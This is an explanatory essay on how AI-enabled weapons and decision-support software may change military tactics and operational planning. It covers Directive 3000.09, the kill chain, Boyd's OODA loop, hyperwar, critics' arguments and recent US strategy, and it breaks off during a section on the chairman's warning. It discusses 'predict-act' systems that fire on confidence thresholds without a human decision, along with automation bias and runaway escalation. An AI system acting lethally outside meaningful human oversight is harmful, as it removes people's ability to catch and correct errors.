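# AI-enabled weapon systems and their expected effect on military tactics and operational planning

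## The systems, the levels of war and the claims to be tested

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from large sets of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use it in headquarters to sort sensor reports and propose targets or plans, and in weapons to recognise objects and steer towards them. Strategists expect both uses to change tactics (how units fight a battle) and operational planning (how staffs arrange battles into a campaign). The term "AI" does not make clear which system they mean. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) examine the military uses one by one and conclude that a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another.

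### Decision-support software and weapons with some autonomy

A decision-support system is software that sorts data or proposes options for a commander or staff, who formally decide. Wood and colleagues date such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. Developers now train them on data to pick out vehicles in drone video, search intercepted calls or, with a large language model (the text-generating software behind chatbots), draft a briefing. The best-known fielded example is the Maven Smart System, a digital map and targeting platform from the American company Palantir. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region) used it by March 2026.

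Weapons with some autonomy, such as the V2U attack drone that Russia has fielded, carry out part of an attack by themselves. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the V2U fully autonomous. It also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything itself, from planning the route to choosing how to strike. The two statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" means less than it appears to, and the field often uses the phrase this loosely.

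Most military drones have much less autonomy than that. A remotely operated aircraft may hold its course or follow waypoints unaided, but a distant person chooses the targets. INSS's *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, from the US National Defense University, draws this distinction. The radio link to that person is the weak point because jamming, hills or distance can cut it. The usual remedy is terminal guidance, which is onboard software that steers a drone or missile through the last part of its flight to a chosen target.

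### Directive 3000.09

The official American line between kinds of autonomous weapon dates from November 2012. In that month, as Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* recounts, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09. The definitions here come from the 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

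The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes systems that an operator can watch and stop, which the directive calls "operator-supervised".

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may automatically find and track potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target. Fire-and-forget missiles also qualify if crews use them in a way that makes it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target in view when it switches on.

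The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. If an operator marks three tanks on a screen and sends a drone to hit them, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same drone into a valley to hit any tank of a given model, it is autonomous. The airframe, camera and warhead can be identical in both cases, so an outsider who examines the wreck may be unable to tell whether the drone was autonomous or semi-autonomous.

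A US Department of Defense directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive bans no type of weapon, although Lawfare reports that people inside and outside the department widely believe that it does. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike.

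Some critics find these definitions too broad. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers mundane systems that have existed for decades. Others find it too narrow because it seems to leave out software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, hold that the directive does not cover programs that recommend targets, even where those programs shape a decision to kill. Bondar and Mande, in the CSIS paper, in effect reply that the definition depends on what a system does, so software that selects targets and directs weapons onto them without an operator would meet it, whatever the software runs on. They want the department to say so in the text. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous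 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a debate in which no one can agree on what the central term means.

### Levels of war and the kill chain

Military writers divide war into levels. The tactical level covers single battles and engagements, and the arrangement of forces in them. Tactical decisions include where a company places its machine guns and when a drone team strikes a supply truck. The operational level is the campaign, which links battles to strategic aims. A commander at that level decides which river crossings to attempt, in what order, and with how much fuel. Command and control means the authority, people and systems through which a commander directs forces at either level.

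Success at one level of war does not necessarily lead to success at the next. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls how the United States measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and the count was a poor guide to the Viet Cong's determination to keep fighting. General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought it an effective measure. An increase in the number of trucks a drone destroys per day is likewise evidence about tactics, and showing that it helps the campaign requires a separate argument.

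At the tactical level, the unit of analysis is often the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike. In the common six-step American version, a force finds a possible target, fixes its position and identity, tracks it as it moves, targets it (chooses a weapon, checks the risk to civilians and gets approval), engages it, and assesses the damage. Image recognition and data fusion now help with finding, fixing and tracking. Decision-support systems help with targeting by ranking targets and matching weapons to them, and terminal guidance helps with engagement. Assessment relies on much the same imagery as finding, so the same recognition software can be used for both.

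Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which analysts ask a system for targets in their area. The system combines intercepted calls, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. Then the target prepares to move. The analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead, but the one munition available has a larger blast radius. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the target's escape against the added risk to civilians. People make every decision in this example, but they choose from options the software generated. Legal experts told CNN that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in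 the kill chain AI may be used.

The American officer John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) describes the same sequence more generally. Wood and colleagues place decision-support software in its first three phases.

### How a staff makes a plan

Larger operations need a deliberate plan, which the US Army makes using the military decision-making process. The Department of the Army's 1997 field manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, sets out seven steps that current study guides for soldiers still teach. The central term is "course of action", which means one of the candidate plans that staffs develop and compare for carrying out a mission.

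| Step | What happens | Where software can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | The staff takes in the higher headquarters' order, gathers maps and data, and divides up the time | Searches and summarises documents |
| Mission analysis | The staff works out what the order demands and what enemy, terrain and supplies allow | Fuses intelligence into one picture |
| Course of action development | The staff drafts several candidate plans | Generates candidates |
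| Course of action analysis | The staff war-games each plan, move by move, against likely enemy reactions | Simulates or scores the moves |
| Course of action comparison | The staff weighs the plans against set criteria | Ranks the plans |
| Course of action approval | The commander chooses or amends a plan | No formal role |
| Orders production | The staff writes the order and sends it out | Drafts text |

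Software is much further along in some of these rows than in others. Maven belongs mainly to mission analysis, since the CSIS paper describes it as a tool for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions. Programs that generate courses of action are at an earlier stage, and the one Gallitelli uses as his case study, COA-GPT, is experimental.

Planning tools attract interest because staffs are short of time. An old Army rule of thumb says that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the time before an operation for its own planning and leave the rest for subordinate units to make their plans. In practice, that third is often too short. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an Army handbook, reports that units in training and on operations often skip steps. If so, a fair test would compare a planning tool with the hurried, incomplete process that staffs actually manage, rather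 than with the manual's full seven steps.

### Eight claims

Most of what strategists expect from these systems comes down to eight claims.

1. AI shortens decision cycles. Software reads sensor data and drafts options faster than analysts can, so a force gets from detection to order sooner.
2. Shorter cycles win battles. Gallitelli takes a maxim of naval warfare, to strike effectively first, and extends it to every kind of fighting. The idea owes much to Boyd, whose loop has its critics.
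3. Cheap mass beats quality. The hope rests on attritable systems, uncrewed systems cheap enough that their owner can accept losing them. Enough of them, on this view, will overwhelm a smaller number of better and costlier weapons.
4. The battlefield becomes transparent. Ukraine's Delta software, by the CSIS account, already draws on drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors and reports that civilians send to a chatbot. With that many sensors and software to read them, the argument runs, no large force can gather unseen.
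5. Command centralises, or else it decentralises. A general who can see every platoon on one screen may be tempted to direct every platoon. The same picture on a lieutenant's tablet could strengthen mission command, the practice of setting the aim and leaving subordinates to choose how to reach it. Both forecasts have supporters.
6. Staffs shrink, because software takes over the sorting, drafting and checking that now fill a headquarters with officers.
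7. Plans improve. Staffs can consider more courses of action and test each one harder. Gallitelli grants the promise but warns that a program which scores plans by numbers will leave out morale, leadership and the enemy's will.
8. Human approval remains a real check on the machine. The main worry here is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence or one's own judgment. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from a British defence institute, warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, technology may end up "driving human decision-making rather than enabling it".

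The claims depend on one another, and some of them conflict. The first is about speed, and a trial can settle it for a given task. Its military value depends on the second, which involves an enemy who reacts. The eighth is in tension with both, since the minutes a force saves may be the ones in which somebody would have noticed a mistake.

### Four grades of support

Support for a claim of this kind may be observed in war, measured in a trial, derived from a model, or merely asserted.

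An effect counts as observed in war when somebody has recorded it in combat. The CSIS paper, for instance, puts drones' share of strike missions in the war in Ukraine at roughly 80 percent on both sides. Such figures are valuable because they come from real fighting, but many things change at once in a war, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. The 80 percent figure shows that both armies depend on drones. Testing the claim about cheap mass would also require knowing what fewer, better weapons would have done in their place.

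In a trial, researchers or armed forces have people or machines perform a task with and without the software under controlled conditions, then compare the results. This isolates causes far better than a war does, so a careful trial can be stronger evidence than a battlefield anecdote. But trials are artificial, because nobody is shooting and a script or a colleague stands in for the enemy.

A model shows what follows if its assumptions hold, often using equations for how fast two sides destroy each other. It can also expose faulty reasoning in an argument. Gallitelli cites a 1988 US Congress publication on one such model, developed by the analyst Joshua Epstein. The publication concluded that no model of this kind could predict a real conflict, because nobody can quantify leadership, morale or tactical skill.

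The rest is assertion, which here means expert judgment, official statements, analogies with past wars and sellers' brochures. Some of it is well argued and may prove right, but there is reason to discount it. The naval tactician Wayne Hughes, whom Gallitelli also cites, found that people consistently overrate weapons before their first use in war.

Much of the case for military AI still rests on models and assertion, partly because of secrecy. Wood and colleagues concede that they had to rely on "educated guesswork" for some systems, and they complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. Governments also disclose little. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss the reviews that its own directive requires.

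The other cause is that major wars are rare. In a book that Gallitelli draws on, the historian Christopher Lawrence used 752 battles to study what decides combat, but the latest took place in 1991, long before armies had machine-learning software in the field. Few wars have been fought with such software since then, and they differ in terrain, weapons and opponents. Many of the forecasts are about a war between the United States and China, whose forces last fought each other on a large scale in Korea, from 1950 to 1953. Those forecasts can rest only on models and assertion.

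## The argument that faster decisions win, and its critics

The claim that AI shortens decision cycles usually comes with the claim that shorter cycles win battles. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, writes that in future wars, whoever uses technology "to reach the best decisions first, wins". But the first decision a force can reach is often not the best one, and much of the dispute is about whether speed or quality matters more.

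### Boyd and the dogfight

The argument comes from air combat. John Boyd, the American officer who devised the OODA loop, flew fighters briefly at the end of the Korean War and then spent six years at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), recounts that Boyd would bet any challenger $40 that he could outmanoeuvre them within 40 seconds, and never lost.

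Boyd wanted to explain why American F-86 pilots had beaten the Soviet-built MiG-15 over Korea, by about ten to one according to Hammond, even though the MiG climbed better and flew higher. The usual explanation is that the F-86 pilot had a better view and powered controls, which let him switch from one manoeuvre to another sooner. After a few switches, the MiG pilot was reacting to a position that the F-86 had already left. Boyd drew the general rule that one should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better yet, get inside his OODA loop (slide reproduced on the website Slightly East of New, 2010).

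Boyd soon applied the rule far beyond fighters, to cases including Israel's hostage rescue at Entebbe in 1976 and Germany's defeat of France in 1940. According to a second paper from Slightly East of New (2010), he ended a briefing on air combat by claiming that his idea also explained the nature of war, with references to mathematical logic and quantum mechanics. Hammond writes that after the Gulf War of 1991, commanders and news anchors used Boyd's phrase "getting inside the enemy's decision cycle" to explain the American victory.

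The ratio of aircraft losses in Korea is weak evidence for such a broad theory, because no one measured how quickly the pilots made decisions. Many of the American pilots were also better trained than their opponents. According to Hammond, the ratio against MiGs in Vietnam was closer to one to one.

### Three premises

When applied to AI, the argument has three premises. The first is that AI shortens each step of the loop. Software goes through drone video faster than analysts can (observe), merges reports into one picture (orient), drafts and ranks options (decide) and matches weapons to targets (act). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he gave the example of the US Army, which wants to cut the time between a satellite image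 of a target and usable data at an artillery battery from hours to minutes. Air forces have timed people and software on some planning tasks, so measurements support this premise, but only for the steps they timed.

The next premise is that the side with the shorter loop acts on fresher information. Suppose an enemy column drives at 20 kilometres an hour and a force needs 30 minutes to get from sighting to strike. By then the column could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the sensor saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the force needs only 3 minutes, the radius falls to 1 kilometre and the area to about 3 square kilometres, a hundredth of the size.

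In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre describes Iraqi commanders who located American troops and reacted, but by then the Americans had moved on. His account doesn't measure the effect of faster decisions, since the two armies differed in much besides the age of their information. The benefit of newer information also depends on how fast the target changes, so for an attack on a bridge, yesterday's report is as good as one from a minute ago.

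The last premise is that the slower side loses coherence. Its orders fit a situation that has passed and contradict what its units see, and after several rounds the units stop acting as one force. Boyd cared most about this effect. Price (2023), who teaches at the US Air Force's staff college, quotes him on the aim of wrapping an adversary in "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, chaos".

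Nobody in this debate reports measuring how decision speed affects a force's cohesion. Doing so would require an index of cohesion and battles in which decision speed differed while other conditions stayed roughly equal. Other conditions were not equal in the famous collapses. France had its best armies in the wrong place in 1940, and Iraq's army had been under air attack for more than five weeks before the ground assault in 1991.

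All three premises also depend on relative speed. If both sides buy similar software and become ten times faster, neither gets inside the other's decision loop. The argument also assumes that the slower side needs to respond. A defender who has laid mines and dug in can often wait, however quickly the attacker makes decisions.

### Hyperwar

John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, took the argument furthest in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2017). They define hyperwar as conflict in which human decision making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that each cycle takes almost no time. People give broad instructions, and machines plan, execute and adapt.

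Proponents also cite advantages other than speed. They point out that commanders make worse decisions when tired, while software does not tire. Once one copy of a program works, a force can run thousands on cheap hardware, which gives it in effect an unlimited supply of decisions. It can also install a program that has learned to attack air defences in every aircraft in the fleet at once. Above all, they argue, machines could coordinate many sensors and weapons at the same instant. This would let a smaller force be stronger than the enemy at the point of attack, then disperse before enemy reinforcements arrive.

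To illustrate this, they wrote two fictional battles. In one, a drone swarm and a cyberattack overwhelm an American destroyer within minutes, and the captain orders the crew to abandon ship. In the other, dated 28 May 2027, a destroyer with automated defences detects the cyberattack in microseconds, launches its own swarm and survives. The stories make the idea vivid, but they aren't evidence for it because both endings are invented.

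*Hyperwar*, an excerpt from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, begins with the limits of human attention. Armies put three to five units under each commander because nobody can direct a hundred subordinates at once. Software could coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones without those layers of command, and a defender with only human commanders might be unable to keep track of them. Scharre quotes Chen Hanghui, a Chinese military scholar, on a "singularity" at which the human brain can no longer follow the battle and people must hand most decisions to machines. Scharre finds the prospect troubling, since people who cannot follow a war may be unable to stop it, but he calls it unlikely in the near or even the middle term.

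In the later interview he guessed that something close to hyperwar might arrive in 30 or 40 years, and much sooner in cyberspace, where nothing has to travel. Elsewhere, physical movement limits the pace. An exchange of missile salvos might last several hours because missiles take time to fly, and even a very fast ground invasion would take days. The limit set by flight times is more certain than his forecast, because better software does little to shorten them.

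Armed forces may adopt AI-enabled weapons they distrust because they fear that an opponent will act faster. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked what the United States should do if its competitors' machines made decisions that were bad but faster. This is the optimists' best reply to critics who would go slower, because a force that prefers careful decisions may lose the chance to make them. But the reply assumes that fast, bad decisions beat slow, good ones, which is the point in dispute. That assumption is most plausible where each side is racing to shoot first, as in missile defence.

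### A bottleneck in the planning cycle

A headquarters' own planning steps, as well as flight times, limit how fast it can act. If a staff plans on a 24-hour cycle and software makes one 4-hour step, such as drafting courses of action, ten times faster, that step takes 24 minutes. The whole cycle shortens by only 3.6 hours, or 15 percent, to 20.4 hours.

Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If a cycle takes T hours and software makes a step of t hours s times faster, the new total is T − t(1 − 1/s). The saving can never exceed t, however large s is. In a 24-hour cycle, software that did a 4-hour step instantly would still leave 20 hours. Software that made its steps ten times faster would have to take over about 13.3 hours of the work to halve the cycle. If the step runs alongside a longer one, such as waiting for a reconnaissance flight to return, speeding it up saves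 no time.

In the example, a vendor could truthfully advertise a tenfold gain that the brigade would hardly notice. The gain could still be useful. A staff could pass the 3.6 hours to subordinate units, which are usually short of planning time, or use them to debate the plan. Scharre makes a similar point about warning of nuclear attack, where faster processing could give leaders more time to think. In both cases, speeding up one step leaves more time for another, which is a different benefit from the one Boyd's followers promise.

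Staffs may not keep the time that AI saves them. In *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (2020), Zach Hughes, an American attack pilot, writes that each time engineers made fighters easier to fly, air forces gave the pilot more to do, first with radar and missiles, then with guided weapons and electronic attack. He expects armed forces to do the same with AI, demanding more from each person as the tools improve.

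### From a duel to a campaign

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that the OODA loop, a model of a dogfight between two pilots with similar aircraft and one clear aim, fits much else. A campaign contains thousands of people whose loops differ in length, and many of those loops depend on one another. A division, for example, can decide no faster than it gets fuel reports. A false report at the bottom can also spread upward before anyone checks it, and more speed makes that worse because each level has less time to notice the error.

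Daniels also distinguishes speed from timing. The best moment to act may be later than the earliest possible one, as in an ambush. A commander who makes several decisions before the enemy moves has no new enemy action to react to. The enemy may also reason differently, so a staff that assumes the enemy's decision process matches its own may rush to pre-empt a decision the enemy was never going to make.

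Boyd saw part of this problem. James Johnson quotes him in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) as saying that decision cycles take longer at higher levels of organisation, so quick decisions at lower levels have to fit inside the "larger and slower rhythm" above them. If the lower levels run ahead, the force loses its cohesion, and on this reading a side can bring about in its own force the collapse it hopes to cause in the enemy's.

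Allen and Husain would answer that machines can speed up every level of command together. They expect a strategic commander with sensors across a whole theatre to understand the situation there almost immediately. But bargaining with allies, waiting for political approval and moving supplies cause much of the delay at higher levels, and more computing power does little to speed up any of these.

### Orientation

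Johnson's main criticism is that enthusiasts have misread Boyd. The familiar diagram of Boyd's loop has four boxes in a circle, and speed means going round it faster. Boyd's fuller version, from 1995, treats orientation as the most important part. Orientation is the mental picture a person uses to make sense of what he sees. It draws on culture, past experience and new information, and changes with feedback from each action. In Boyd's words, orientation "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". If a commander's picture is wrong, he will make the same mistake more often by going round the loop faster.

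Johnson concludes that automating the decision loop makes people more important, because software trained on past data will do poorly in new situations, and an intelligent opponent will try to create such situations. He adds that soldiers tend to rely on the machine when they are under stress and have too much data, so automation bias is likely to be worst when they most need to question what it shows them.

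Johnson is persuasive about what Boyd meant, but that does not establish what wins wars. He reports critics who call Boyd's loop unoriginal, unfalsifiable and short of evidence, and he responds that Boyd offered it as a helpful analogy and never meant it as a tested model. If so, the analogy cannot show that either orientation or speed decides wars. Johnson's case against the machines therefore has to rest on what is known about machine learning and novelty, and that evidence has changed since 2022.

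The optimists can also use his reading of Boyd to support their own case. If orientation matters most, software that merges many reports into one map helps with the most important step. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, objects to the assumption behind such maps. In *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022), she argues that the military version of the loop treats ambiguity on the ground as noise around a single clear signal. Sometimes there is no such signal, because whether a village is hostile, for example, may depend on who asks and on what soldiers did there last week.

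### Cheap prediction, scarce judgment

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, approach the same problem through the study of firms. The best-known version of their argument is *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), but they set out the reasoning earlier in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, which roughly match Boyd's four steps. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information and "judgment" to mean deciding what is worth having and what is worth risking for it. In an example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a machine can forecast rain, but a person must decide whether getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella.

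Machine learning has made prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to raise demand for the data and judgment used with it, both scarce in war, much as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. An example from Scharre illustrates the need for judgment. Software may learn to tell whether a man in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake, but it is harder to tell whether he is an enemy, because in some places civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits.

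How far AI helps therefore depends on the task, and Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks in two directions.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do well: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People do better: strategy and command |

The table shows that general claims about speed need qualification, since supply clerks may gain a lot while a corps commander gains little. It also suggests that harm will come from systems with a clear goal but poor data, which will act quickly and wrongly.

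Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue that if software becomes good at solving a certain problem, a clever opponent will change the problem. The opponent may adopt tactics absent from the training data, feed the sensors false information or place forces where any strike will cause a scandal. For this reason they think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, the opposite of what the speed argument predicts.

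One reply to Goldfarb and Lindsay is that people can often exercise judgment in advance. A ship's captain, for example, decides which objects the defences may shoot at, and the system then applies that decision to every incoming missile. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept this where someone can define the conditions precisely, though they note that it would tempt organisations to concentrate decisions at the top. They doubt that conditions in most of war can be defined that precisely. Their evidence comes mainly from business and the history of military technology, so the forecast of longer wars relies on analogy, and nobody has tested it.

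### Can a machine infer the unexpected?

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen go further than the economists, arguing in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that machine learning uses the wrong kind of logic for command and that no amount of data or computing power will change this.

The argument depends on a distinction between induction and abduction. Induction goes from many cases to a pattern. If bridging units moved forward before most past offensives, they will probably do so before the next. Abduction starts from a puzzling fact and infers the best explanation. Suppose the bridging units have moved to a stretch of river with no roads on the far bank. No past pattern explains this, but a good intelligence officer may guess that the enemy wants the units to be seen. Hunter and Bowen argue that commanders need abduction in war, that machine learning is inductive, and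 that neither kind of reasoning can replace the other. If they are right, a faster machine would still give unsuitable answers.

They were writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular kind of task. In a note, they dismiss general AI as science fiction and say that no known research programme could lead to it. The argument still has force against narrow systems. An image classifier sorts pictures into the categories it has learned, but it cannot indicate that a tank in the picture is there as a distraction.

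The strong version does not hold for current language models. Developers train them inductively, on vast amounts of text, but how a system learned does not determine what it can do afterwards. Given the report about the bridging units, a current model will offer several explanations, including deception, rank them and suggest what to look for next. Models that repair software routinely guess at the cause of an unexpected failure, test the guess and revise it. This is abduction by any practical definition, whether or not the model understands anything. The sceptic Bill Ault maintains in *Cognitive Predators* that such models only complete patterns and will never produce the insight that changes how people see a problem, but he proposes no test that could prove him wrong.

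A weaker objection, about reliability, still stands. Scharre describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Petrov reported a malfunction because he knew the system was new, he thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense, and ground radars had detected nothing. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. His reasoning is a textbook case of abduction. When Scharre's interviewer suggested that a language model might have reasoned similarly, Scharre answered, "They might, maybe," and asked how reliably they would do so.

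That question is hard to settle for war. A programmer can test a guess about a bug within seconds, but an enemy, unlike a bug, tries to mislead and will choose a ruse whose most plausible explanation is false. Researchers also have no real surprise nuclear attacks against which to check a model's record. So the objection has changed from a claim about what machines can never do to a question about how often they are right, which researchers can at least partly test. Human commanders should face the same test, since deception has fooled many of them.

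### Prediction without feedback

The newest criticism concerns software that also acts. Sam White, of the US Army War College, published it as his own view in the college's online journal on 9 November 2026. White (2026) thinks the loop is turning into a straight line, in stages. Software first merges observing and orienting into instant recognition, as when an F-35 fighter projects a single picture onto the pilot's visor. Then it begins to forecast the enemy's next moves. Finally it predicts one outcome with a confidence score and, if the score passes a preset threshold, acts without a human decision. In this last stage, which White calls "predict-act", the commander decides beforehand when the machine may fire instead of deciding each time whether to fire.

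Boyd's loop was adaptive because the result of each action came back as a new observation. White fears that predict-act systems will lose this correction and act on predictions without any understanding of why the predicted events would happen. He points to 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs helped to wipe roughly a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes, too fast for people to step in. Two armed forces with automated responses might escalate in the same way after a single faulty sensor reading.

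Some of his examples fit better than others. He lists the Phalanx gun as a predict-act system, but Phalanx tracks its own shells and corrects its aim, so it gets plenty of feedback about whether it is hitting the target, though none about whether it should be shooting. The same is true of Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance, for which an operator has normally chosen the target. Machines can supply feedback about aim in milliseconds, but feedback about the decision to attack usually arrives later and from elsewhere, for example in a radio call saying that the aircraft was friendly.

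A confidence threshold is a weaker safeguard than it seems. If a system acts only when it is at least 99 percent confident, and its confidence scores are accurate, about ten of every thousand actions it takes right at the threshold will be mistakes. A ship's crew under missile attack may accept that error rate, but two nuclear powers in a crisis could not. The scores are accurate only while conditions resemble the training data, and an enemy who can fool the sensors can cause false predictions with very high confidence.

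White does not propose to stop, but he wants commanders to set higher thresholds in ambiguous crises, have teams attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and make restraint the automatic response to uncertainty. He also wants "circuit-breakers" like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Scharre doubts the comparison because nobody can suspend a war for all sides the way an exchange can suspend trading. One side can still pause its own machines, but if the reasoning behind Work's question is right, it may be afraid to.

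A reader replying to White's article develops the point about Boyd, arguing that the merged picture on a pilot's visor improves observation, but that orientation remains a human task, which the software may simply bypass. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* offers a similar standard for buyers. When software generates plans or predicts the enemy, its accuracy in isolation matters less than whether the people and machines together can adapt as conditions change. Buyers applying this standard would measure how quickly a staff notices that its plan has failed, as well as how quickly it produced the plan.

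### The precedent of network-centric warfare

American defence leaders made a very similar promise near the end of the twentieth century. Their plan, called "network-centric warfare", was to link sensors, headquarters and weapons so that everyone would share one picture of the battle. They expected that a smaller force that knew more could then act sooner and beat a larger one. Hughes writes that the idea failed to live up to its promise, and quotes a commentator who said that a "fog of systems" had replaced the fog of war.

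Goldfarb and Lindsay explain that the networks improved awareness of the battlefield, but people then had to connect incompatible systems, negotiate access to data, fix software and keep intruders out. Headquarters grew larger and needed more educated staff. They see a recurring pattern in which automating one part of the loop moves the work to another. Industrial machines extended what armies could do, and digital networks extended what they could see, which left people with far more information to interpret.

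Optimists can fairly answer that network-centric warfare delivered more data than staffs could read, and that AI can now read it. This makes the precedent less damaging than Hughes suggests. But optimists who give this answer concede that the earlier programme wrongly assumed that speeding up one step would speed up the whole force. If the pattern Goldfarb and Lindsay describe holds, work will next back up where people have to make judgments. Trials that time a single task cannot detect that delay. Researchers would have to time the whole cycle, from the first report to the effect on the enemy, and count the people needed to run it.

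## What armed forces have written into strategy and doctrine

American defence leaders have made the speed argument official policy, and Chinese leaders have adopted a version of it. They present it in strategies, which set aims, deadlines and spending priorities, and may later write it into doctrine, the standing guidance on how units fight and staffs plan. These texts are good evidence of what leaders intend and assume but poor evidence of what works, because officials also write them to win budgets and impress rivals, and seldom include test results.

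### Two American strategies

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) replaced earlier strategies for AI and for data. Its aim is "decision advantage", which covers five outcomes: understanding the battlefield, adaptive planning of forces, "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains", reliable supply and efficient administration. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, writes in the foreword that the department has seen the benefits of AI and learned about its limits, but gives no examples.

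Hicks's department described how it would get results but did not report any. It promised "campaigns of learning", in which developers and users would try out tools together in experiments and exercises, and wide adoption of tools that passed rigorous testing. It also wanted to deploy software in "hours or days, not months or years". A team can fix a map display that quickly, but it needs longer to find out how a targeting model performs against an enemy who has learned to fool it.

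Secretary Pete Hegseth goes much further in the strategy of the Department of War (2026), a six-page memorandum dated 9 January. He orders the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force. Units should ask how they would have designed each procedure if today's AI had existed and redesign it accordingly, rather than only add software to existing routines. The strategy includes seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision) for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting.

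Hegseth states the underlying assumption as "speed wins". He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he tells his department that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, a term AI researchers use for the match between what a system does and what people intend.

The memorandum cites no trial, exercise or study of combat to support these claims, but it requires officials to measure how fast they deploy tools, how long operational cycles take, how much people use the tools and how the tools affect missions. Usage may be high simply because commanders have ordered it. Only the effect on missions would show whether a force fights better, and it is the hardest of the four to define.

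Some of Hegseth's orders could make good evidence harder to get. Exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a funding review, although these exercises would show how well units do without it. He also lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", whereas Hicks's department had treated testing as the route to adoption. In its place he wants continuous field experiments, with feedback from operators within days. Operators can quickly report that a tool is slow or confusing, but they are less likely to discover in a few days that it fails under jamming.

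In *From Data to Victory* (2026), Robert Grossman, a data scientist, and Emily Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, call the rush to deploy AI "the wrong race". They argue that a force rarely needs the latest model, and gains more from knowing its data well and fitting a good enough model into a working system. In one of their examples, British controllers in the Second World War directed fighters towards German bombers without a computer, using a simple rule called the Tizzy angle. The rule raised the interception rate to about 90 percent when the controllers knew the bombers' altitude. They add that language models became good at writing code because examples are plentiful and answers are easy to check, while good data about warfighting are scarce. If they are right, the 30-day rule gives staffs better general software, but the shortage of warfighting data will remain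 the main limit on its military use.

### The chairman's warning

In a speech on 16 September, General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, told commanders to expect an enemy who jams their signals, tracks their movements in real time and sends autonomous systems to hunt them (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*). He drew on Ukraine, where some small drones now have terminal guidance. He said a new Russian recruit may survive as little as 20 to 30 minutes at certain points on the front.

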